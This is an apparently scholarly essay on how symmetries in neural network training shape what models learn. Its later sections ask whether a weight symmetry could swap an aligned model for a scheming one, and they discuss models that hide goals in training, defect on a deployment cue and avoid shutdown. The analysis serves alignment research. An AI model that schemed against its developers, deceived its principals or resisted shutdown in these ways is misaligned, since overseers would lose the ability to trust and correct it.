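The built-in symmetry is imperfect for 8 and 16 orientations because rotating a grid of pixels by less than 90 degrees requires blending pixels. In a third experiment, on microscope images of colorectal tissue, an ensemble of only five networks was more consistent than its members.

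Finite ensembles can't match the theorem exactly. For very wide networks, the number of members needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so halving the error takes about four times as many networks. Augmenting with only some rotations also leaves a gap. An ensemble trained on 16 orientations gave the same answer after over 90 percent of rotations by arbitrary angles. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) extends this analysis to reinforcement learning, where a system learns which actions earn reward. It bounds how far an infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks can deviate from the full symmetry when the augmentation covers only part of it.

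*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* tests what happens when training doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The experiments used ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks trained on MNIST digits with random quarter turns. Some networks had filters whose shape is unchanged by a quarter turn, and others had filters with a lopsided shape, which rules out the matching change of weights. The off-distribution test used grayscale photographs. A perfectly symmetric ensemble would score 4 in both columns.

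| Filter shape | Initial weights | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Symmetric | 3.97 | 3.89 |
| Lopsided | Symmetric | 3.96 | 3.82 |
| Lopsided | Lopsided | 3.91 | 3.66 |

The differences are larger on photographs, as expected, because the networks were trained on rotated digits but not on rotated photographs. A finer measure compares the probabilities an ensemble assigns to each class before and after a rotation. On photographs, the gap in these probabilities was about 16 times larger for the ensemble in the last row than for the one in the first.

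The theorem does not explain why even the lopsided ensembles came close to symmetry. They also became more symmetric during training. This suggests that augmented training may pull an initially asymmetric population toward symmetry, though nobody has proved this in general.

### From many runs to one

Most developers train one large model rather than many, and the theorem implies little about a single run, which rarely starts from symmetric weights. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (Huang, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) proves a version of the theorem for a continuous-time model of SGD and calls it "not very informative for a single model".

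Several recent papers present ways to make individual networks more symmetric. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) combines augmentation with regularization to push training toward fully symmetric networks. If training reaches one, f and f ∘ g become a single outcome, just as weight decay merged the two responses to x₂. Dong and colleagues trained Bayesian networks on 5,000 clothing pictures in all four orientations. With ordinary training, 92.7 percent of a network's answers agreed with its most common answer across the orientations. When they built the network from rotated copies of a smaller trained network and then continued training, agreement rose to as much as 96.8 percent.

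Dong and colleagues also report that with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, imposing the symmetry earlier made the final network less symmetric. They attribute this to Adam's separate scaling of each weight. But a quarter turn only rearranges a filter's entries, and Adam's update rule works the same way whatever order the weights are in, so something else in the setup may be the cause.

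Some datasets already contain the variation that augmentation would add. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) trained convolutional networks to sharpen coarse pictures of turbulent flow in a channel. The networks became more nearly equivariant under rotations as the number of training samples grew, even when nobody added rotated copies. The effect was stronger in the middle of the channel than near the wall, presumably because a wall gives the flow around it a preferred direction.

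Huang and colleagues average the weights from many moments near the end of a single run. They assume that by then the weights fluctuate around a perfectly symmetric solution, so that averaging cancels the fluctuations. If the moments are far enough apart, the part of the loss due to asymmetry falls in inverse proportion to the number of moments averaged. In their experiments on images and molecules, averaging improved symmetry by more than the general improvement in performance would explain. But the analysis requires that the loss rise in every direction away from the solution, so it doesn't cover the unused input, where w₂ can take any value without affecting the training loss. If w₂ starts at 0.8 and there is no weight decay, it stays at 0.8 throughout the run, and averaging doesn't change it.

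## What does a symmetry prevent training from learning?

If training is equivariant under rotations, it learns every rotated copy of a task exactly as well as the original. It therefore needs enough data to distinguish the version people care about from the others. For some tasks, this takes so much data or computation that training fails.

### One rule and all its copies

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, considered inputs with n features, only one of which matters. The label is 1 if x₁ is at least some threshold, and 0 otherwise. If we rotate all the inputs, the label depends on a mixture of features, such as 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. A rotation-equivariant learner does equally well on both problems. So if it could learn the first from a few examples, whatever the distribution of inputs, it could learn any flat boundary from a few examples.

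A classical theorem rules this out. Every learner needs a number of examples proportional to n/ε for some flat boundary and some distribution of inputs, where ε is the error rate we accept. If we rotate this hard problem until the label depends only on x₁, it stays just as hard for an equivariant learner.

Learners without the symmetry can do much better. Logistic regression is a standard way of fitting a flat boundary. Ng proved that when it has an ℓ1 penalty, which depends on the choice of coordinates, the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of features. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles that logarithm. In an experiment with 100 training examples and one relevant feature, the ℓ1 version still had a low error rate with 1,000 features, while the error of the rotation-equivariant ℓ2 version rose quickly toward 50 percent, no better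 than guessing, as features were added.

Li and colleagues point out a weakness in Ng's theorem. The hard problem depends on the learner, so a problem that is hard with one learning rate might be easy with another.

### Guessing on an unseen coordinate

Li and colleagues give a simple task that is hard for every rotation-equivariant learner. Each input is a list of d numbers. One entry is either 1 or −1, the rest are 0, and the label is the nonzero entry. With d = 4, for example, the input (0, 0, −1, 0) has the label −1.

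Suppose the first entry was zero in every training example. Flipping its sign turns the new input (1, 0, 0, 0) into (−1, 0, 0, 0) but leaves the training data unchanged. An equivariant learner therefore answers 1 with the same probability p on both inputs. It is wrong with probability 1 − p on the first and p on the second, so its average error is one half.

Li and colleagues explain this with inner products. Once the training set is fixed, a learner that is equivariant under rotations and reflections can base its answer only on the inner products between the new input and the training inputs. An input with an unseen coordinate is orthogonal to every training input, so these inner products are all zero whether that coordinate is positive or negative.

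With fewer than d/2 examples, at least half the coordinates are unseen. The learner is wrong half the time on those, so its overall error is at least 25 percent. If d is 100 and there are 40 examples, the error is at least 30 percent.

The argument with p relies only on sign flips, so it also applies to a fully connected network trained with Adam if the first layer's initial weights are symmetric around zero. In a linear model, an unseen coordinate is an unused input like the one in the previous section, so the model has the wrong sign for it with half of all seeds.

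A model that shares one weight across all coordinates,

f(x) = w(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d),

can learn the task from one example. Any example pushes w to be positive, and a positive w gives the right sign everywhere. Training this model is not equivariant under flipping a single coordinate, because the matching change would make one coordinate's weight negative and leave the others positive, which the architecture does not allow.

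### How large the gap can be

Li and colleagues' main theorem concerns inputs of 2d numbers, each an independent draw from a standard Gaussian distribution. The label is the sign of

(x₁² + … + x_d²) − (x_{d+1}² + … + x_{2d}²),

so it tells us which half of the list has the larger sum of squares. Any learner that is equivariant under rotations and reflections needs at least on the order of d² examples to get its error below a certain constant. A suitable two-layer convolutional network needs a number that depends on the desired accuracy but not on d.

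The d² comes from counting rotated copies. With two inputs, rotating x₁² − x₂² by an eighth of a turn gives 2x₁x₂, up to sign, which looks like a different rule. With 2d inputs, the copies include a family with one member for every rotation of d-dimensional space. Such a rotation has d(d − 1)/2 independent angles, or 499,500 when d = 1,000. The number of clearly different copies is exponential in the number of angles, and each label provides at most one bit of information about which copy is correct. The inputs provide no information about this, because a Gaussian cloud looks the same after any rotation.

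Unlike Ng's theorem, this one gives a single task that is hard for all these learners. Changing the depth, width, learning rate or momentum of a fully connected network does not help if training remains equivariant. But the convolutional network in the proof squares the inputs and adds up each half separately, so the answer is almost built into its design.

In experiments, Li and colleagues trained more ordinary networks to judge whether the first color channel of a 32 by 32 image had a larger ℓ2 norm than the second. Convolutional networks with ten channels in each hidden layer consistently beat fully connected networks with thousands of neurons per layer. They did so on Gaussian noise, which the theorem covers, and on photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection that the theorem does not cover. So fully connected networks seem to be at a disadvantage even when the inputs are not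 perfectly symmetric.

Adam is not equivariant under rotations, so Li and colleagues use reorderings alone to prove a smaller gap for it. Each input is a row of d pixels with two white ones, and the learner must tell whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one black pixel between them. Suppose pixels 6 and 7 were black throughout training. Swapping them changes no training image, but it turns an image with pixels 5 and 6 white into one with pixels 5 and 7 white, which has the opposite label. A learner that is equivariant under reorderings needs at least d/10 examples to reach 25 percent error. A convolutional network that fits its training data learns the task perfectly from nine examples with 99 percent probability, however long the row is.

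### Measuring how much the copies differ

Even with unlimited data, training may take too long. Abbe and Boix-Adserà study this with a quantity they call the G-alignment. Let G be a group of input transformations that leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, and let f be the function to learn. Then

C = max over h of E_g[(E_x[f(gx) h(x)])²],

where g is a random member of the group and h can be any function with E_x[h(x)²] = 1. In words, we look for the single function h that best matches the transformed copies of f. For each copy we square its average product with h, and then we average over all the copies. If C is large, one guess is partly right about many copies. If C is tiny, every guess is nearly useless for most of them.

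The table gives C for some functions of 100 inputs that are each 1 or −1, with all combinations equally likely. Here the group contains all reorderings and sign flips.

| Function | Different copies, ignoring sign | G-alignment |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 100 | 1/100 |
| x₁x₂ | 4,950 | 1/4,950 |
| Product of 50 inputs | about 10²⁹ | about 10⁻²⁹ |
| Product of 99 inputs | 100 | 1/100 |
| Product of all 100 inputs | 1 | 1 |

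Abbe and Boix-Adserà's lower bound applies to equivariant gradient descent with squared error and random noise in every update. Let L₀ be the loss of a network that always outputs zero. After k steps,

P(loss ≤ L₀ − ε) ≤ ηR√(kC)/(2τ) + C/ε,

where η is the step size, R limits the length of the network's gradient on each example, and τ is the standard deviation of the noise. For the product of 50 inputs, suppose ηR/(2τ) is 1,000 and training lasts a trillion steps. The probability of improving the loss by even 0.01 is then at most about three in a million.

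To prove this, Abbe and Boix-Adserà compare training on a copy of f with training on data whose labels are all zero. When C is tiny, the two gradients are almost the same for most copies, and the noise hides the difference. Both runs therefore end with nearly the same distribution of weights, although the all-zero run received no information about the real labels. Equivariance makes every copy equally hard to learn, so the result also holds for f itself.

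### What fully connected networks can learn

Any function whose inputs are each 1 or −1 is a weighted sum of products of those inputs. Abbe and Boix-Adserà use this expansion to determine which functions a fully connected network can *weakly learn*, meaning do at least slightly better than always answering zero. The advantage may shrink as the number of inputs d grows, but no faster than 1 over some fixed power of d.

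If the initial weights are independent and symmetric around zero, noisy gradient descent can do this efficiently only if the sum includes a product of a few inputs, or of all but a few, with a non-negligible coefficient. Here "a few" means a number that stays bounded as d grows. For every function that meets this condition, some two-layer network can weakly learn it, so adding layers does not enlarge the set of learnable functions.

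One function that fails the condition depends only on how many inputs equal 1. It is 0 if that count is even, 1 if dividing it by 4 leaves a remainder of 1, and −1 if the remainder is 3. Reordering the inputs never changes the function, so earlier arguments based on reorderings could not show that it was hard to learn. Sign flips do change it, and they reduce its G-alignment to at most 2⁻ᵈ.

Data can also separate copies gradually. For x₁x₂x₃ alone, the lower bound on the number of training steps grows like d³. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ avoids this bound because training can find x₁ first. Finding x₁ distinguishes the first input from the others, which makes x₂ easier to find, and then x₃.

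Symmetry does not explain every failure to learn. The product of all d inputs has the largest possible G-alignment, but fully connected networks with Gaussian initial weights failed to learn it in experiments. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) shows that gradient descent can learn this function efficiently if every initial weight is 1 or −1 at random, but not if those weights also include enough Gaussian noise. Both initializations are symmetric under reorderings and sign flips, so these symmetries cannot explain the difference.

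Building a known symmetry into the network does not make learning easy in general either. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (Kiani, Le et al., 2024) measures difficulty by the number of queries a learner needs, where each query returns a limited-precision average over the data, such as a gradient. Learning an arbitrary yes-or-no function of n bits that stays the same when the bits shift around a circle takes on the order of 2ⁿ/n queries. There are only n shifts, so knowing the symmetry reduces the number of queries by at most a factor of about n.

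### A sum that training cannot find

The bound based on G-alignment needs noisy gradients, and Abbe and Boix-Adserà acknowledge that this noise can itself hinder training. They also prove a result for ordinary SGD, but it relies on an assumption from cryptography. The task is to compute

x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d (mod 8)

from inputs that are each 1 or −1, when the training labels contain some random noise. A short computer program can do this without any training. But SGD on a fully connected network with independent, symmetric initial weights is equivariant under sign flips. If it can learn this sum, it can also learn the sum after somebody has secretly flipped the signs of some inputs.

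Let S be the set of inputs whose signs stayed the same. The flipped sum equals twice the sum over S minus the sum of all the inputs. Modulo 8, twice the sum over S depends only on the size of S and the product of its members. For example, if S has two members, twice their sum is 4 or −4 (which are equal modulo 8) when their product is 1, and 0 when their product is −1. So anyone who could predict the flipped sum could work out the product of the inputs in the hidden set S.

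Solving a system of linear equations would reveal the hidden set if there were no noise, but cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm can predict the product when there is. If they are right, SGD on these networks cannot learn the sum modulo 8 to high accuracy in time polynomial in d.

Both of Abbe and Boix-Adserà's results use perfectly symmetric inputs, which real data rarely provide. The one-hot task shows that such inputs are not always necessary. Its inputs lie along the coordinate axes, so most rotations change their distribution, yet the learner still has to guess on unseen coordinates. The argument requires only that training be equivariant and that some transformation leave the actual training set unchanged.

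### Only data can separate the copies

Suppose transformations that leave the training set and its labels unchanged can turn any of m different functions into any other. Equivariant training is equally likely to learn each of these functions, so it learns the right one with probability at most 1/m. In the one-hot task with ten unseen coordinates, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign their signs, so the probability of getting all ten right is at most 1 in 1,024. Training longer or using a larger network does not raise this limit.

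An additional example can break the symmetry. If the training set contains (1, 0, 0, 0) with the label 1, flipping the first coordinate gives (−1, 0, 0, 0) with the label 1, which contradicts the rule. The learner can now get that coordinate right every time. But data that distinguish the copies are not always enough. In the sum modulo 8, the labels contain enough information to identify the right copy, but under the cryptographic assumption SGD cannot extract it in a reasonable time.

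The alternative is to break the symmetry, as the shared weight does in the one-hot task. If training gets an unseen coordinate right on nearly every seed, it cannot be equivariant under flipping that coordinate, so running many seeds can rule out the symmetry.

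## Could a symmetry swap an aligned goal for a scheming one?

A symmetry that made aligned models and schemers equally likely would be a transformation of the weights that meets four conditions:

1. It leaves the training loss, or the expected reward, unchanged.
2. It commutes with every update the optimizer makes.
3. It leaves the distribution of initial weights unchanged.
4. It turns trained aligned models into schemers.

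The first three make a model and its counterpart equally likely, and the fourth makes that relevant to scheming. Two models can do equally well in training without any such transformation between them. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studied small transformers that could solve a task with any of several circuits, meaning parts of the network that do a particular job. The initial weights determined which circuit a model learned, with sharp boundaries between the regions of initial weights that led to each circuit. Unless a symmetry maps one region onto another, the regions can have very different probabilities.

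The first condition is stricter in reinforcement learning because a model's actions affect which situations it meets next. If the swap changes those actions during training, the environment has to respond with matching situations and rewards.

Nobody appears to have published a swap that meets all four conditions, or a proof that none exists. Most of the reasoning below is therefore inference from the theorems in earlier sections. Trying a handful of candidates can't show that no swap exists.

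### Does the same behavior mean the same goal?

Reordering neurons meets the first three conditions. Rescaling ReLU neurons fails the second, since it doesn't generally commute with gradient descent. Neither changes the network's outputs, so whether either could meet the fourth condition depends on what counts as a goal.

On one view, a goal is a pattern in what a system does, or would do, across possible situations. AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, defends this view under the name "goal reductionism". A footnote adds that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behavior changes in some possible scenario. If so, a weight change that preserves every output also preserves the goal.

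The essay opposes "goal realism", the view that a goal is an inner representation that explains behavior. It uses an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Frogs snap at flies, but they also snap at small black dots, which in their surroundings are usually flies. Natural selection therefore could not favor frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at dots. Fodor thought there must still be a fact about which one a frog aims at. Belrose and Pope reply that real representations are too fuzzy to have such precise contents.

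Even a realist should accept that reordering neurons preserves the goal. Suppose neuron 17 represents being at location A, and the part of the network that makes plans reads neuron 17. If we swap neurons 17 and 40 along with their weights, the representation moves to neuron 40, which the planning part now reads. The representation still responds to the same inputs and has the same effects. The goal would change only if a neuron's position in the list determined what it represented.

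Realism allows two networks to have different goals and identical outputs. For example, a model might want to be at B but conclude, on every possible input, that it would fail if it tried, so it would always behave like an aligned model. A realist could call it a schemer, while a reductionist would see no difference. Reordering and rescaling cannot turn an aligned model into this one, because they only move or rescale existing calculations, and this model makes a calculation that the aligned model lacks. The disagreement could still matter, since further training can make two networks that currently compute the same function produce different outputs.

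### Flipping the sign of a goal

Another candidate reverses the sign of whatever represents the goal inside the network. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, analyzed a closely related change while studying how to infer what people want from what they do. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R assigns a value to each action in each situation, and the planner p turns a reward function into a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. They define the negative of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

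(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

So a person with planner −p and reward −R acts the same way in every situation as a person with planner p and reward R. The table shows this for a robot choosing between A and B.

| Pair | Value of A | Value of B | Planner's rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | 1 | −1 | Take the highest | A |
| (−p, −R) | −1 | 1 | Take the lowest | A |
| (p, −R) | −1 | 1 | Take the highest | B |
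| (−p, R) | 1 | −1 | Take the lowest | B |

Preferring the simpler explanation does not help tell the first two pairs apart. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair, and a double negation adds only a little to that length. They also prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner, such as one that ignores its reward function and always follows that policy. They conclude that people can judge what others want only because they share assumptions about rationality that do not come from observing behavior.

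The paper is about people, but the algebra also applies to a trained network. Flipping both signs leaves the network's behavior unchanged, so for a reductionist its goal is also unchanged. I think a realist should agree, because the flip changes only the sign convention. A planner that takes the lowest value treats the values as penalties, so a network that assigns a low penalty to A has the goal of being at A.

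Flipping one sign changes behavior everywhere, so the robot in the last two rows goes to B even during training. This raises its loss and violates the first condition. A schemer would need the flip to take effect only once it expected to succeed.

It is also unclear whether an inner score amounts to a goal. AI Optimists describe a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the model proposed vastly more plans, Belrose and Pope would expect the chosen plan to be one that fools the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the room constantly and never operate, rather than a creative campaign to prevent lawsuits. Reversing the score would change which plan was chosen, but it would not necessarily give the system a coherent opposite goal.

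### Exchanging two concepts

If the training text used two concepts in exactly matching ways, swapping them would be a symmetry of training. Such a symmetry would help defend the counting argument if it swapped helping people with a schemer's goal.

Musat and colleagues specify which exchanges of tokens are symmetries in a family of artificial tasks. Some of these tasks rely on fixed associations between tokens, and an exchange is a symmetry only if it preserves all of them. Six tokens can be rearranged in 720 ways, but if they form three associated pairs, only 3! × 2³ = 48 of those rearrangements keep the pairs together. More relations between tokens can reduce the number further, and natural language has many such relations.

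Some families of words do come close to being interchangeable. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months appear together depends mainly on the interval between them. As a result, language models represent the months as points on a circle. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured the symmetry in 17 million tokens of Wikipedia text in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. After separating the month of May from the verb "may", they found that the interval alone explained 87 percent of the variation in how strongly pairs of months were associated. For the major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales, the corresponding symmetries of music theory explained 82 percent.

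Even these figures overstate how interchangeable the months are, because they cover only how months occur with each other. The text also connects December with Christmas and, in the northern hemisphere, July with summer holidays. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, and the models still learned the circle. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the time of year. So two concepts would be interchangeable only if they related to much of the vocabulary in the same way.

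Helping people and gaining power are much less alike than January and February. People write about them differently, and training rewards helping directly. Swapping them would turn examples of rewarded help into examples of rewarded power-seeking, which would drastically change the training data.

### Redirecting a goal slot

Carlsmith notes that some analyses of schemers treat a model as having a "goal-achieving engine" and a separate "goal slot", so that changing the goal in the slot would immediately redirect the engine. Suppose we replace "help people" with "make paperclips" and change nothing else. A capable engine might still produce good behavior, as the best current way to get paperclips, so the training loss might not change.

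This candidate meets the fourth condition by design but has trouble meeting the others. Early in training, the engine cannot yet scheme, so if the slot already affects its behavior, a paperclip goal will make it behave badly and raise the loss. Later in training, the two models would still normally receive different updates. The paperclip model behaves well because it reasons about training, and an update can strengthen or weaken that reasoning. The aligned model does not use that reasoning to behave well, so it would not receive the matching update.

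A reader's comment on the AI Optimists essay describes a case that would avoid these problems. In it, a program takes as its goal whatever random bits happen to be in the computer's memory. If a network's slot worked like this, every possible content were equally likely at the start, and the content never affected the loss, then swapping two contents would be a symmetry of training. If one of them were the intended goal, the swap could meet all four conditions.

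But gradient descent probably wouldn't connect an engine to a slot whose content never affects the loss. It might if having *some* goal improved performance, no matter which goal it was. The engine would then have to be able to scheme for nearly any goal by the time it started to read the slot. Belrose and Pope also doubt that training would produce a separate slot. They expect it to favor more specialized networks, because an engine that can serve any goal has to retain information that is useless for its current one.

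The closest published results rearrange goals without claiming that training has the matching symmetry. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give an example from the video game Pac-Man in which the three outcomes are death, a cherry and an apple. If we assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in every possible order, death has the highest value in two of the six cases. In the other four, an agent that maximizes value stays alive. They prove a general version for decision procedures that can be redirected from one outcome to several others.

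Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply this to the goals a model might learn. They call a goal training-compatible if the trained agent's behavior on the training data is optimal for it. They then consider a new situation where the agent can either shut down or go on to states it can visit repeatedly. If a goal favors shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the repeatable states produces a goal that favors avoiding shutdown, because the agent can now collect the larger reward repeatedly. Among the training-compatible goals in each orbit that lead to a definite preference, at least n/(n + 1) favor avoiding shutdown, where n is the number of repeatable states. With nine such states, that is at least 90 percent.

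Turning this fraction into a probability requires a further assumption. Krakovna and Kramar make the simplifying assumption that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible ones. A swap that met the first three conditions could justify part of that assumption. In Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, the rearranged values can be the rewards that developers use in training. In that case, "most" refers to most choices of reward, not most seeds.

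The rearrangement can also fail to preserve training behavior. Krakovna and Kramar claim that a training-compatible goal stays training-compatible however rewards are rearranged among states the agent did not visit in training. But if one of these states is a single move away from a visited state, moving a huge reward there could make that move better than what the agent did. The claim holds if the agent cannot reach the unvisited states from its training situations. Schemers do not meet this condition, because they behave well in training in order to reach something later.

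*counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) compares a count of goals to a map projection, which can make Greenland look almost as large as Africa. Similarly, a neat rearrangement of goals may not correspond to any transformation of the weights that training preserves. Turner concluded in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) that the counting argument provides almost no evidence for scheming.

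### A cue that never changed in training

A schemer has to respond to some sign that training is over. Training might not determine how a model responds to such a sign, much as it left the weight on the unused input undetermined in an earlier example. Let a tiny model compute

f = b + wd,

where d is 1 throughout training and −1 after deployment. The robot goes to A if f is positive and to B if f is negative. Training aims for f = 3. Since d is always 1 in training, b and w have equal gradients, and their difference never changes.

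| | Initial (b, w) | Trained (b, w) | In training | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 0.8, −0.2 | 2, 1 | f = 3, goes to A | f = 1, goes to A |
| Seed B | −0.2, 0.8 | 1, 2 | f = 3, goes to A | f = −1, goes to B |

Exchanging b and w turns one row into the other, leaves the training loss unchanged, and commutes with both gradient descent and Adam. If the two weights start as independent draws from the same distribution, the exchange also leaves the initial distribution unchanged. So a preserved symmetry can swap a model that continues to behave well after deployment with one that stops behaving well.

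Seed B is still not a schemer, because it does not go to A in training as a means of getting to B later. Even if it had other evidence that training was over, such as a message from its developers, it would keep going to A until d changed, whereas a schemer would take the message into account.

The example also relies on good and bad behavior differing only in the sign of one number. A large model would need many coordinated steps to pursue B competently. An untrained response to a cue could produce those steps only if training had built the necessary machinery for some other purpose and the cue happened to activate it. That seems possible for a language model, which learns to imitate many kinds of characters, but most random responses would probably not be that coherent.

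Training may also wear away the differences between seeds. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, studied tokens that never appear in the training data. A language model uses a vector for each token to calculate how likely that token is to come next. Lazić and colleagues proved that in one step of gradient descent with weight decay, the distance between the vectors of two unseen tokens grows by at most a factor of

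1 − ηλ + ηr²p.

Here η is the step size, λ is the strength of the weight decay, r is the maximum length of the network's final activations, and p is the highest probability that the model gives either token on any training example. Once the model has learned that these tokens never appear, p is tiny and the vectors move closer together. With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and p close to zero, the factor is 0.9999, so after 100,000 steps the distance between the vectors is about 22,000 times smaller.

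The proof does not cover AdamW, but Lazić and colleagues saw the same collapse when they trained transformers with AdamW and held out 100 tokens. They also found the collapse in Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 99 tokens reserved for later use. Exchanging two unseen tokens is still an exact symmetry of such training, but it eventually makes almost no difference.

Flipping the sign of an unseen token's vector is not a symmetry in these models, because they use the same vector to read a token and to predict it. Training lowers the probability of tokens that never appear, which pushes their vectors away from the network's typical final activations on every seed. A run that starts from the flipped vector gets pushed in the same direction as the original, so the two vectors do not stay negatives of each other.

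Besides, a real sign of deployment is unlikely to be a new token. News of recent events, for example, consists mostly of familiar words in new combinations. Training adjusts the weights that process those words, so a real model may have no exact equivalent of the undetermined response in the toy example.

### What a symmetry of the inputs can change

The candidates so far came from guesses about which part of a network to change. Another approach is to ask what whole classes of symmetries can do.

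When a symmetry of the data transforms only the inputs, as in Abbe and Boix-Adserà's definition, the counterpart of f is f ∘ g, which does at x whatever f does at gx. If f never copies its weights to an outside server, neither does f ∘ g. If there are finitely many possible inputs, f and its counterpart perform each act on the same number of them. So if schemers do harmful things on more inputs than aligned models do, no symmetry of this kind can swap the two kinds of model.

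This restriction is weaker than it sounds, because useful models do many things that would be harmful at the wrong time. An aligned assistant deletes files when its user asks it to, and its counterpart might delete them when the user asks for a backup. The inputs also have to include ones that could never occur. In the toy example, we can treat b as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Exchanging b and w is then the same as exchanging this constant input with d. Seed B goes to B after deployment because seed A would go to B if the constant were −1 and d were 1, which never happens.

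The network's internal calculations give another restriction. In a fully connected network, the matching change of weights affects only the first layer. If g also maps the actual training inputs onto each other, then on each training input, the counterpart's later layers perform the same calculations as the original's do on another training input. So if the original never calculates in training that it should behave well for now and defect later, neither does the counterpart. A goal realist would look for scheming in those calculations, so they should find the candidate unattractive.

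Symmetries that transform inputs and outputs together can turn a model into one that does things the original never does. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* covers these symmetries if they preserve lengths and the loss stays the same when both an answer and its label are transformed. For example, suppose a driving model trains on roads and their mirror images, with the steering mirrored too. A model that always passes obstacles on the left has a counterpart that always passes them on the right.

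For a joint symmetry to turn an aligned model into a schemer, it must preserve what the developers reward in training but not everything they want outside it. To see why, let V(x, a) be the value they place on act a in situation x, and suppose the symmetry preserves this value everywhere:

V(gx, ga) = V(x, a).

The counterpart of f responds to x with g⁻¹f(gx). By the equation, the value of this act at x equals the value of f(gx) at gx. So if f always chooses a best available act, its counterpart does too. For example, mirroring the roads cannot make a good driver bad if left and right are equivalent, but it could if the training roads were symmetric and the model later had to drive in a country where everyone keeps to the right.

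### Equal lengths and matching histories

Orthogonal symmetries preserve the norm of a network's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), so they cannot turn a network with norm 100 into one with norm 103. If an orthogonal symmetry paired every aligned model with a schemer, the two groups would have the same distribution of norms. A real difference between the groups' average norms would rule out such a pairing, although the symmetry could still swap some aligned models with schemers.

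Similar comparisons are possible for anything else the symmetry preserves. Signed permutations, which are symmetries of Adam's update rule, preserve all the weights' absolute values, including how many are close to zero. An orthogonal symmetry of the loss also preserves how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. If scheming requires extra machinery to track another goal and whether training is still going on, it might well affect one of these quantities. The comparison would need schemers and aligned models trained with the same setup but different seeds. Models that researchers deliberately train to scheme would be unsuitable, because their training is different.

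Symmetries that are not orthogonal can escape this test. Suppose one weight is drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution and training never changes it. The weight has a 5 percent chance of falling between 0 and 0.126, and the same chance of being above 1.645. We can exchange these two ranges, percentile by percentile, without changing the initial distribution or training. This could swap a model that almost ignores a cue with one that responds strongly to it. But we learn nothing new from this swap, because the initial distribution already gives the probability of each range.

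Because equivariance applies at every step of training, the two runs must have the same training loss at every checkpoint, so a swap between robots that had already learned to behave well would not be enough. Suppose a robot wants to be at B before it understands that it is in training. It goes to B, loses reward, and later learns to hide its goal. Its aligned counterpart would have to behave badly and lose as much reward at the same time, then improve by the same amount when the schemer started to hide its goal.

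One could test for such a symmetry by training many models that differ only in their seeds, sorting them into two groups by their final behavior, and comparing the groups' loss records. A symmetry that paired the two groups would give them the same distribution of records. Finding a difference would therefore rule out the pairing, but finding none would not establish it, because very different models can have similar losses.

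The matching histories must also have matching starting points. If developers fine-tune many copies of one checkpoint, a swap that applies only to fine-tuning must leave that checkpoint unchanged. Since gradient descent keeps symmetric weights symmetric, only randomness during fine-tuning, such as the choice of batches, could then lead one copy toward an aligned goal and another toward its counterpart.

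### Swaps that remain plausible

The easiest swap to imagine replaces one schemer's goal with another's. Suppose developers train a model in simulated factories that make two invented products, and a program assigns the products' names at random in every simulation. Exchanging the names then leaves the training distribution unchanged. If some seeds produce a model that schemes to make as much of one product as possible, equally many produce a model that schemes to make the other. The two schemers can have weight vectors of the same length, matching histories, and the same reasoning except for the product's name.

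A swap between two *principals*, the people or organizations a model acts for, could go further. Suppose a model works for Ana and Ben in a simulated office, and a program randomly exchanges their names and roles. In training, what is good for one is always good for the other, so training determines only the sum of the weights the model gives their interests. If that sum is 2, a simple model might give Ana's interests a weight of 1.3 and Ben's a weight of 0.7. If a later decision would benefit Ana by 1 and harm Ben by 1, the weighted total is 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, and the model takes Ana's side. Its counterpart under the swap has these weights reversed and takes Ben's side.

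Unlike this simple model, a model that can plan might secretly serve Ben and treat Ana well in training only so that it can help Ben later. If the developers want it to serve Ana, it is a schemer. Its counterpart secretly serves Ana and treats Ben well in training only so that it can help Ana later. That model has the goal its developers intended, so it is aligned by the definition used here. In this thought experiment, the swap meets all four conditions.

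The swap works because nothing in the training data shows that the developers prefer Ana. The "aligned" model is also strange, since it deceives Ben just as its counterpart deceives Ana. If the developers wanted the model to be fair to both, neither model would be aligned, and the swap would only exchange one misaligned model for another.

Real principals are rarely so interchangeable. Training text describes an AI company differently from its competitors, and users differently from thieves. Even in the simulated office, a model may learn to treat every name the same way, and then it has no favorite to swap. Developers who prefer Ana can also break the symmetry by including conflicts in which training rewards taking her side, provided that the program stops swapping her with Ben in those examples.

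## Does training treat two rules alike when both fit the data?

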